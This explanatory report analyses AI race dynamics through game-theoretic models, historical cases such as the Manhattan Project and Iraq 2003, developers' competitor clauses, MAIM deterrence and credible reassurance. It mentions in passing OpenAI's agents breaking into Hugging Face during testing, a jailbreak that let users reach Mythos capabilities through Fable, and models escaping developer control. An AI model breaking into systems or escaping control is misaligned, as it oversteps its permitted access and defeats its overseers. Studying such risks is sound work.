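During the Second World War the United States learned that its main rival in building an atomic bomb was far behind, which should have made it more careful. From late 1943 an American mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, examined papers that a leading German physicist had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. In April 1945 the mission found a German experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction.

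With a gap this large, Δ/η is well above 1, and the leader should take every precaution. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because he no longer saw a reason for it, but the project went on at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb on 16 July, the day before President Truman began talks with Stalin at Potsdam. The Army did not evacuate the ranches near the test site beforehand. Some of the project's scientists had worried since 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, they remained uneasy until after the test.

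Uncertainty about Germany can explain only why the project started in a hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing. By 1945 the United States wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, had spent close to $2 billion on it, and was thinking about the Soviet Union. Goudsmit later recalled that when he told an officer how wonderful it was that the Americans would not need to use their bomb, the officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

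The model assumes that a state has one rival and a fixed prize, but in 1945 American leaders found new uses for the bomb as its original purpose disappeared. Evidence that an AI rival is far behind might similarly have little effect on a government that has come to want the technology for other reasons. Qian's interviews in Washington suggest the same, since nobody could tell him how large a lead would be enough to slow down.

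### What the models leave out

Both models assume that information either exists or doesn't, although real actors spy, leak, boast and hide. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their paper. They also take each state's budget as given, so no state can stay out of the race, and assume that both states know how decisive the race is. A state that wrongly believes its rival considers the race decisive might cut safety even if it doesn't think so itself.

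None of the three information conditions quite fits the discovery of an unknown system. An actor that learns of a rival's system through a leak may know something about the rival without the rival knowing anything about the actor. The rival then has no reason to change its behaviour until it sees the actor speeding up.

The actor may also be wrong about the gap. Suppose a leader with an enmity of 0.9 is ahead by 0.9 but believes its lead is only 0.09. It will choose a safety level of 0.1 and create a 90% risk in a race it could have won safely. Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models ranged from two months to eight, so such errors are quite possible.

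In an earlier draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that in the model every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. In practice, the first precautions may reduce it very little. If a safety level of *s* reduces performance by *s*² instead of *s*, equal rivals with an enmity of 0.9 and an *m* of 10 raise their safety from 0.22 to 0.33, and the risk falls from 78% to 67%. They also noted that states may not know how much their safety research achieves, and that a cautious state may then invest less in it.

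In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a system can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser's precautions matter too. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. With an enmity of 1, capabilities from 0 to 1, no luck and neither capability known, the risk of disaster is 50% if only the winner's safety counts. It rises to 62.5% if the loser's safety makes up a quarter of the total, and to 75% if it makes up half.

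*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses a race in which each state can use a technology now or wait until it understands the risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits unless it catches up. A more capable laggard that is very hostile may use the technology without waiting, even while it is behind. With such a rival, the race can become safer when the laggard catches up, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model close races are the most dangerous.

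### The case for racing

In the race models, speed reduces safety, but some people think faster development can make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting the race. The argument is that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, because findings from weaker ones may not carry over, and that they may be able to use powerful systems as research assistants. If so, a developer that slows down also slows its safety research. Supporters of racing add that AI's benefits would arrive sooner, and that if AI speeds up AI research, even a short lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

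Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the supporters' view as a game in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does.

They object that this leaves out the dangers of racing itself, which include losing control of a hastily built system and provoking a rival to attack before it falls behind. These dangers would reduce the payoff from racing. If the reduction were 1.5 for each side that raced, racing alone would bring 2.5 and mutual racing 0.5. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. The outcome would depend on trust, which either side could destroy by starting to race.

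Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first developer of human-level AI would necessarily be able to dominate everyone else. A developer that lost the race but could still catch up would have less to fear. In the race models, this lowers η, so developers take more care.

Their objections don't fully answer the point about safety research, because researchers probably do learn more from stronger systems. But researchers need time to apply what they learn, and a developer that releases each system as soon as it works may never give them that time.

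### The Intelligence Rising games

Researchers can't rerun a real AI race under different conditions, but they can simulate one with human players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually formed four teams, two for states such as the United States and China and two for technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among the technologies on a chart. Teams made these choices without seeing one another's, and could keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. If a team built a radically transformative system, meaning one that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually determined whether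 it was safe.

When all research in the game was public, the companies almost always began to race. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. This is consistent with the models, in which public information can be dangerous in close races, although the players may also have raced because they expected an AI game to be about racing.

Several teams often reached the most advanced systems on the same final turn. Each team rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system meant a bad outcome for everyone. If two teams each had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both were safe would be only 64%. Slowing down therefore does less good if a careless rival finishes anyway.

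Secrecy did not reduce tensions either. Espionage was common, and some teams signed agreements to stop advancing but continued in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about races, and especially that a losing side might turn to military force.

The games are weak evidence of how often any of this would happen in reality. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and judged the players' moves. They also wrote the paper, with a fourth author who led the discussion of their recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups were already interested in AI, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about AI risk.

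Some of the findings also follow partly from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would outrun governments unless the governments acted early, so it is not very surprising that government policy often failed to keep up. The facilitators also didn't run matched games that differed only in what the teams knew. This means the games can't test whether information about a rival raises or lowers the risk, though they can suggest ways a race might go wrong.

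### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Leading developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. Several allow the developer to reduce those safeguards in response to a rival's actions.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models with a "High" capability for severe harm to have sufficient safeguards before release. But OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. According to The Decoder, an internal safety group advises on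 safeguards, but OpenAI's management makes the final decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause allowing adjustments drew criticism.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival would prevent two developers with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since neither could go below the other. But a careless third developer could still lead both to lower their standards. If two companies have safety levels of 0.8 and 0.7 and a third releases a dangerous system at 0.3, the first two could drop to just above 0.3 and still be more protective than the third.

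When a developer relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so, the added risk depends on the type of danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives criminals a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second unprotected model with the same abilities may add little risk, because the criminals can already use the first. But if each model has an independent 10% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe, two such models raise the total risk to 19%. A rival's lack of safeguards is therefore a much stronger reason to relax protections against misuse than protections against accidents.

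Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers use them. This condition is looser than OpenAI's, since it doesn't require a rival to have released anything dangerous.

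Anthropic's policy of October 2024 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

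A rule that ties caution to a lead resembles the leader's strategy in the race model, where safety is Δ/η. A company might understandably adopt such a rule if it believes a pause would hand the lead to someone less careful. But outsiders measure leads badly, and the rule offers the least protection in a close race, when the model predicts the greatest danger.

OpenAI's clause is harder to trigger with an unknown system. It applies when a rival releases a system, so a rumour or leak about an internal model would not be enough. OpenAI would also have to confirm that the system was dangerous and poorly protected. It could do this for an open-weight model, but could hardly do so for a model it couldn't use. The clause doesn't prevent fear of a hidden rival from speeding up development in other ways.

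OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the April 2025 clause may change or disappear. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It took these steps after the Hugging Face break-in and after finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Its competitors had not stopped, so a close race does not always prevent a developer from slowing down when its own system alarms it.

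## Denying access, sabotage and preventive attack

An actor that doesn't expect to get ahead of a rival can try to slow it down. The mildest way is to deny it access, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from Chinese customers. Export controls go further because they let a government stop companies from supplying foreigners even when the companies want to. Covert sabotage damages a rival's project while hiding who did it. In an open attack, a state uses military force and the victim knows who did it.

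Sabotage and preventive attack are harder to undo than denying access, but their effects don't always last longer. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 chip to comply with the rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on it, although the United States restricted that chip too in October 2023. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly started a more determined nuclear weapons programme, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011).

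### The controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. A government order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the company's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

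The US government cited national security as its reason for the export controls, according to Gokkoyun (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Gold reports a more specific explanation from the government, that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. This reply only partly answers the concern, because the same jailbreak is more dangerous on a stronger model.

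Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports instead that the government never explained the controls, and notes that they came after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic evidently knew about the jailbreak complaint, because it responded publicly, but it may not have received a fuller explanation. The timing doesn't show that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic caused the controls.

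The government relaxed the export controls in two steps. On 27 June Anthropic announced that it could again supply Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a review of the security concerns that Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic had agreed to add filters against harmful cyber requests, give the government early access to new models, share information about jailbreaks and contribute to joint safety research. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way of rating how serious a jailbreak is. A drawback of the new filters was that for some weeks they would send some routine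 programming tasks to an older model.

The controls lasted 18 days and probably did little to hold back China. Anthropic already barred companies under Chinese control, so most of those who lost access were Americans and citizens of friendly countries. The controls may have hindered distillation, however. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, and the controls roughly halved the five weeks in which it could have done so.

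The controls also gave foreign governments a reason to build their own models. American developers learned that a strong model might need official approval. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

### Why a promise may not prevent a war

Denying a rival access can delay it for weeks or years. A government that thinks a delay won't be enough may consider attacking before the rival's system is ready. To justify an attack, it would have to show that the system will shift power by a large amount, that the shift will happen soon, that the rival can't credibly promise restraint, and that the attack would work.

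The third premise comes from bargaining theory. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Two states could always divide whatever they are fighting over and avoid the losses of fighting. They may still go to war because each hides what it knows about its own strength, or because one can't commit to keeping the bargain later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything.

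Suppose a state and its rival dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The state has a 60% chance of winning today, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. War is therefore worth 45 to the state and 25 to the rival, and both would prefer a deal that gave the state 60 and the rival 40.

In a year, however, the rival will have an AI system that cuts the state's chance of winning to 20%. War would then be worth only 0.2 × 90 − 15 = 3 to the state, so the rival would never have to offer it more than 3 for the remaining nine years. Even if the rival gave up all of the first year's 10, the state could count on only 13 from peace. Fighting now is worth 45, so the state does better by going to war. The rival would be willing to promise it 60, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise once it was stronger.

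If the state's chance of winning fell by only 4 points a year, fighting next year would still be worth 0.56 × 90 − 15 = 35.4. Adding the first year's 10 makes peace worth up to 45.4, slightly more than fighting now. The two sides could then keep bargaining each year as power shifted. A slow rise in a rival's power is therefore less dangerous than a sudden one, even if the total shift is nearly as large.

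For AI, each premise is open to doubt. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, because the holder would have to make itself nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. The last premise is doubtful because a developer can keep copies of a model in several places, and its researchers will remember their methods after they lose a data centre.

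### The threshold for an attack

Let *p* be the probability that the rival's project has the dangerous capability or soon will, S the loss from the resulting shift in power, and K the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack seems worthwhile if

*p*S > K

This is the earlier action rule with much larger stakes. If S is 100 and K is 60, the threshold is 60%. In the earlier example, a ministry that had seen both an announcement and a passed test put the probability at 8/11, or 73%. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 72.7, which is more than K, so under the rule it would attack.

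But 27 of the 99 laboratories that announced a breakthrough and passed the test had no breakthrough. A government that attacked whenever it had evidence this good would hit a programme without the capability 27% of the time, even though its estimate was above the threshold.

The rule also assumes that an attack always succeeds and that a mistaken attack does no more harm than a justified one. Fairly small changes to either assumption reverse the decision at *p* = 8/11.

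| Assumption | Expected loss averted | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack always works | 72.7 | 60 | Yes |
| The attack works 80% of the time | 58.2 | 60 | No |
| Attacking by mistake costs a further 50 | 72.7 | 73.6 | No |

Better evidence is more useful here than it was for milder responses. With a threshold of 60%, a second test can change the ministry's decision, because a failure would lower the probability to 37%. A second pass would raise it to 96% and cut the share of attacks that are mistaken from 27% to under 5%. But a fifth of the real systems would fail the second test and escape attack, and others might be finished while the ministry waited.

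Unlike the work discussed so far, *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, treats the rival's programme as a choice. A state would not arm if others could see it arming and would attack in response, so war becomes possible only when others can't see whether it is arming.

In a simplified version, the attacker has no evidence of whether the rival has built the system. If the rival never built it, nobody would attack, so it could safely build. If it always built, the attacker would always attack, making building pointless. In equilibrium, the rival builds with probability *p* = K/S, which leaves the attacker equally well off on average whether it attacks or does nothing. When K is 60, the rival builds 60% of the time and 40% of attacks are mistaken. When K is 20, it builds 20% of the time and 80% are mistaken. If attacking has fewer drawbacks for the attacker (a lower K),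 rivals build less often, but a larger share of attacks hit states that have built nothing.

In Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state watches another's nuclear programme advance but can't tell exactly how close it is to a bomb. The watching state has little reason to attack while the bomb seems years away, since it can attack later. The danger of an attack grows as its estimate of the rival's progress rises, even if the estimate is wrong. A leak about a strong AI system could suddenly raise rivals' estimates of its developer's progress.

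### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

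After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger Iraqi nuclear programme than anyone had expected. Intelligence agencies feared missing something again, so analysts tended to read a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Saddam Hussein was also vague about his weapons because he didn't want Iran to know how weak he was. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 Iraq War as their main example of a preventive attack on a state that wasn't arming.

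Uncertainty about Iraq's weapons only partly explains the 2003 invasion. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the nuclear inspections reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. A few more months of inspection would have done little harm compared with a war, and a government that wanted only to settle the nuclear question would probably have waited. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, whatever weapons he had.

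The planners also underestimated K. Before the Iraq war, the White House budget director suggested it would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The Congressional Research Service later counted about $815 billion by 2014, and the fighting killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. If S is 100 and a state estimates K at 10 when K is really 100, the state will attack at any probability above 10%, even though no probability would justify attacking.

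A smaller, more recent error concerned China. Al Bayan's Arabic-language *An Algorithmic Error Could Ignite a War* relays an account from the magazine The National Interest. On 26 September 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials found out that the claim was false.

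### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage can deter states from bidding for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which a state expects retaliation if it attacks. Under MAIM, a state expects its project to be sabotaged before it is finished.

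The argument is that the first state to control superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate the others. Knowing this, the others would watch their rivals and disable any project that got close, starting with limited measures and escalating if those failed. Since every state can foresee this, none would try to be first.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims in this argument. One is a prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage the attempt and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The other is a recommendation that the two countries advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage. The prediction could be correct even if that arrangement were terrible to live under.

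The threat could also fail in more than one way. Suppose there is a 70% chance that China would act, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The threat would work 42% of the time. There is a 30% chance that China does nothing and the American project goes ahead, and a 28% chance that China acts but the United States doesn't back down.

### Whether rivals can see enough

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't watch one another's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials who had been watching China for years. A breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to detect it and respond. A rival of the United States would also have to watch at least a dozen laboratories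 that work on frontier models, many at several sites. A spy who can see how close a rival is to a breakthrough can also steal its methods, so the rival will resist being watched and may spread false information.

Deterrence by sabotage weakens when a rival misses bids for dominance or mistakes ordinary AI development for a bid. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to a state and ordinary development is worth 40, and sabotage reduces either to nothing. If the rival detects 80% of bids and mistakes 10% of ordinary projects for bids, a bid is worth 20 on average and ordinary development 36, so the state holds back. If the rival detects only 50% of bids and mistakes 20% of ordinary projects, a bid is worth 50 and ordinary development 32. The state then does better by making the bid, because the bid is more likely to succeed and restraint protects it less from sabotage.

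As successful sabotage makes bids rarer, a larger share of attacks will be mistaken. If 10 of every 100 projects are bids, a rival with the better detection rates would sabotage 8 of them and 9 of the 90 ordinary projects, so more than half of its attacks would be mistaken.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this. They wanted states to learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers, and suggested that AI might eventually help with verification. AI Frontiers replies that such tools don't yet exist and may arrive too late. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, focuses on one activity, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems, with little human involvement, do the research that produces better AI systems.

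This gives states a clearer line to defend than progress in general and would spare most data centres, but it would still be hard to tell when a developer had crossed the line. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show that its chips have switched from serving customers to running research. A rival would need sources inside the company, and those sources would also be the best placed to steal its methods.

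Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, disagree with MAIM about how vulnerable AI projects should be. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the threshold calculation, resilience makes an attack less likely to work, and good defences reduce S. With *p* at 8/11, S at 100 and K at 60, an attack that works 90% of the time averts an expected loss of 65, which is more than K, so it looks worthwhile. If resilience cuts the success rate to 70%, the attack averts only 51 and is no longer worthwhile.

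A supporter of MAIM could answer that a state safe from sabotage is free to bid for dominance. The disagreement is partly about whether a successful bid or a needless war is the greater danger. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, together with mutual restraint, to threats of preventive war.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for such a programme are also reasons to expect an attack on it. The programme makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and other states understand this. But a nuclear-armed state that understands this would see the American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited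 war to stop it.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, the United States might hide its progress, or rivals might expect to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman reject the first because an unaware rival would not be racing, so the United States would have no need to race. They think secrecy is unrealistic for a project that needs so many chips, people and so much electricity. The third would require a very close race with no time left for safety. Espionage further weakens the case for racing, because the United States gains little if rivals can steal the results, and rivals have more reason to attack if they can't.

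They illustrate the pull towards racing with a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance of disaster from China's if it holds back. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead. Their wider argument changes that result, because going ahead could also lead to a ruinous war. If the chance of such a war is 15%, the total risk of going ahead rises to 23.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and the state should hold back. The same is true for any chance of war above about 11%.

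They conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both get 10 by cooperating and 1 by racing. The payoffs printed for the mixed cases fit this description only if the column player's number comes first, so that a state racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. The threshold was two thirds in the earlier illustrative game, and it is lower here only because a state gains so little by racing alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the players in his game models take into account shared risks such as misuse and misaligned systems.

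The argument's weakest assumption is that rivals are well informed. A Chinese leadership that thinks of AI mainly as a tool for factories and hospitals might tolerate a frontier project for years, so the United States could race for some time without provoking an attack, contrary to the argument. But if Beijing changed its mind late, it would face a large shift in power with little time to respond, which is the most dangerous situation in Powell's model.

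Poor information can also lead to attacks that the argument doesn't predict. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts repeatedly treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power, even though a private company built it. A government that reasons this way might mistake a commercial model for a military project. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that countries behave unpredictably in this competition because it is all about expectations.

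In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes the unusual argument that faster development could increase stability. She thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what it will do, and faster development would shorten that period. It would also make any shift in power more sudden, so her argument depends on uncertainty being the larger cause of war.

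In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, human players advised the American government after the arrival of an AGI. Those who believed that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). RAND has since designed a game, Breakwater, to study when competitors in an AI race turn to cyberattacks or military force, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes the game's results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can't yet show how often such a race would end in an attack.

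Experts differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely. At the other end they put a 2025 article by Burdette and colleagues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, about six ways AI could cause the next big war "and why it probably won't".

### What could reassure a rival

If the commitment problem makes war possible, a state that expects to lead in AI could try to solve it by making its promises believable. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest use a formal model to examine what it would take for the United States to earn such trust.

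State A will soon have a decisive advantage over State B. A may be restrained, and gain nothing from using the advantage against B, or aggressive, and gain V. B doesn't know which. A first sends a signal, which loses it *m*, and B then decides whether to attack. If B attacks, each side loses *c*. If B doesn't attack and A later uses its advantage, B loses more than *c*. If neither acts against the other, each gets 0, apart from A's loss from the signal.

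Whether the signal works depends on when A incurs the loss *m* that backs it. Suppose an aggressive A would gain V = 80 by breaking its promise. If it incurs the loss only when it breaks the promise, it will keep the promise as long as *m* is at least 80. If *m* were 50, it would break the promise and still gain 30. Public pledges work this way, because a government that breaks one loses its reputation.

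A can't convince B that it is restrained by spending money that is gone whatever happens later. A restrained A would pay up to 30 to avoid an attack that would cause it a loss of 30. An aggressive A would pay up to 110, because avoiding the attack also lets it gain 80. B therefore learns nothing from seeing A pay, since an aggressive state will match any amount that a restrained one would pay. The same is true of spending spread over future years.

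| Signal | When A pays | What it takes to reassure B |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands (a public pledge) | Only if it breaks the promise | *m* of at least V |
| Sunk cost (money already spent) | At once, whatever it does | No amount works |
| Installment cost (continuing expense) | Later, whatever it does | No amount works |
| Reducible cost (a refundable deposit) | At once, with a refund if it keeps the promise | *m* of at least V |

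In the cases that work, B learns that A would lose by attacking, but not whether A is aggressive. B could tell an aggressive A from a peaceful one if the aggressive one feared leaving its advantage unused so much that it would rather fight at once. The penalty would then have to be at least V + *c*, or 110 in the example.

The difficulty is that V could be very large. World dominance might be worth more than any reputation, and a state that had achieved it might not care what others thought. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and a dominant army might take the chips back.

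Intentions can also change. If a restrained A might turn aggressive with probability *p*, and B would then lose V_B, B should attack when *p* is above *c*/V_B, which is the *p*S > K rule again. With V_B at 100, B will tolerate a chance of up to 30%. A penalty larger than V would also deter a government that turned aggressive later, but a new government might value dominance more highly than the penalty allowed for.

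The United States could instead make itself unable to attack first, for example by building weapons that fire only in response to aggression or AI systems that refuse to help with conquest. Nobody can yet build AI systems that refuse reliably. A rival state would also have to be sure that the systems it knew about had these limits and that there were no systems it didn't know about.

Weaker measures may be enough if B is already uncertain. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that A would get it and an 80% chance that A would then use it. The combined probability is 33.6%, above the 30% threshold. If regular diplomacy, tighter control by Congress over the use of force and rules written into American AI systems lowered the 80% to 70%, the combined probability would fall to 29.4% and B should not attack.

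Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are close. In the example, a pledge could cut the chance of A using its advantage to 70% but raise the chance of A getting one from 60% to 65%. The total would then be about 32%, still above the threshold.

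## Mutual restraint and shared information

A state that can't make credible promises may still be able to let its rival watch what it does. If each side can see whether the other is slowing down, both can slow down without relying on promises, and either can speed up again if the other cheats. In the one-shot race models, learning a rival's capability often made both sides less careful, but neither side could respond to what the other did next.

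At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, their July 2026 paper on when two firms can stop a dangerous race by themselves.

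### Why visible stopping limits a race

In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

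Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's development lowers that profit. The hazard λ is the yearly rate of disaster, so a hazard of 0.1 means a chance of just under 10% in a year. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, each firm's profit grows at a rate of only 0.1 a year when both develop, because its rival's development cancels two-thirds of the gain from its own.

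Suppose the hazard starts at 0.15 and doubles every two years. If the firms could bind each other, they would stop at once, because the hazard already exceeds the 0.1 they gain by developing together. But a firm that looks only at its own development sees a gain of 0.3, so it has reason to continue until the hazard reaches 0.3, which takes two years. By then there is a 35% chance that the disaster has already happened.

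If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will continue beyond two years. At that point, the gain from continuing alone no longer outweighs the risk, so a firm that stops knows its rival will stop too and won't get ahead. Under other assumptions about profits, the firms may stop sooner and at different times, but never later than this limit.

Perfect visibility keeps the race from going on forever, but the firms are still less careful than both would like. They take two years of risk that neither would have chosen if it could have relied on the other to stop.

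### The advantage of stopping second

When one firm stops developing, its rival may not find out until later. During this detection lag, the rival keeps developing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster its rival might cause. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to stop first.

Suppose the technology has become very dangerous, with a constant hazard of 0.4, and the firms discount future profits at 20% a year. If both firms stop at once, each gets the equivalent of 5 years of current profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each gets 2 years' worth. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 1.25 years' worth. The table shows what the firms get if one stops first and the other stops as soon as it finds out.

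| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.14 | 4.09 |
| 2.5 years | 2.50 | 4.29 |
| 1 year | 3.33 | 4.62 |

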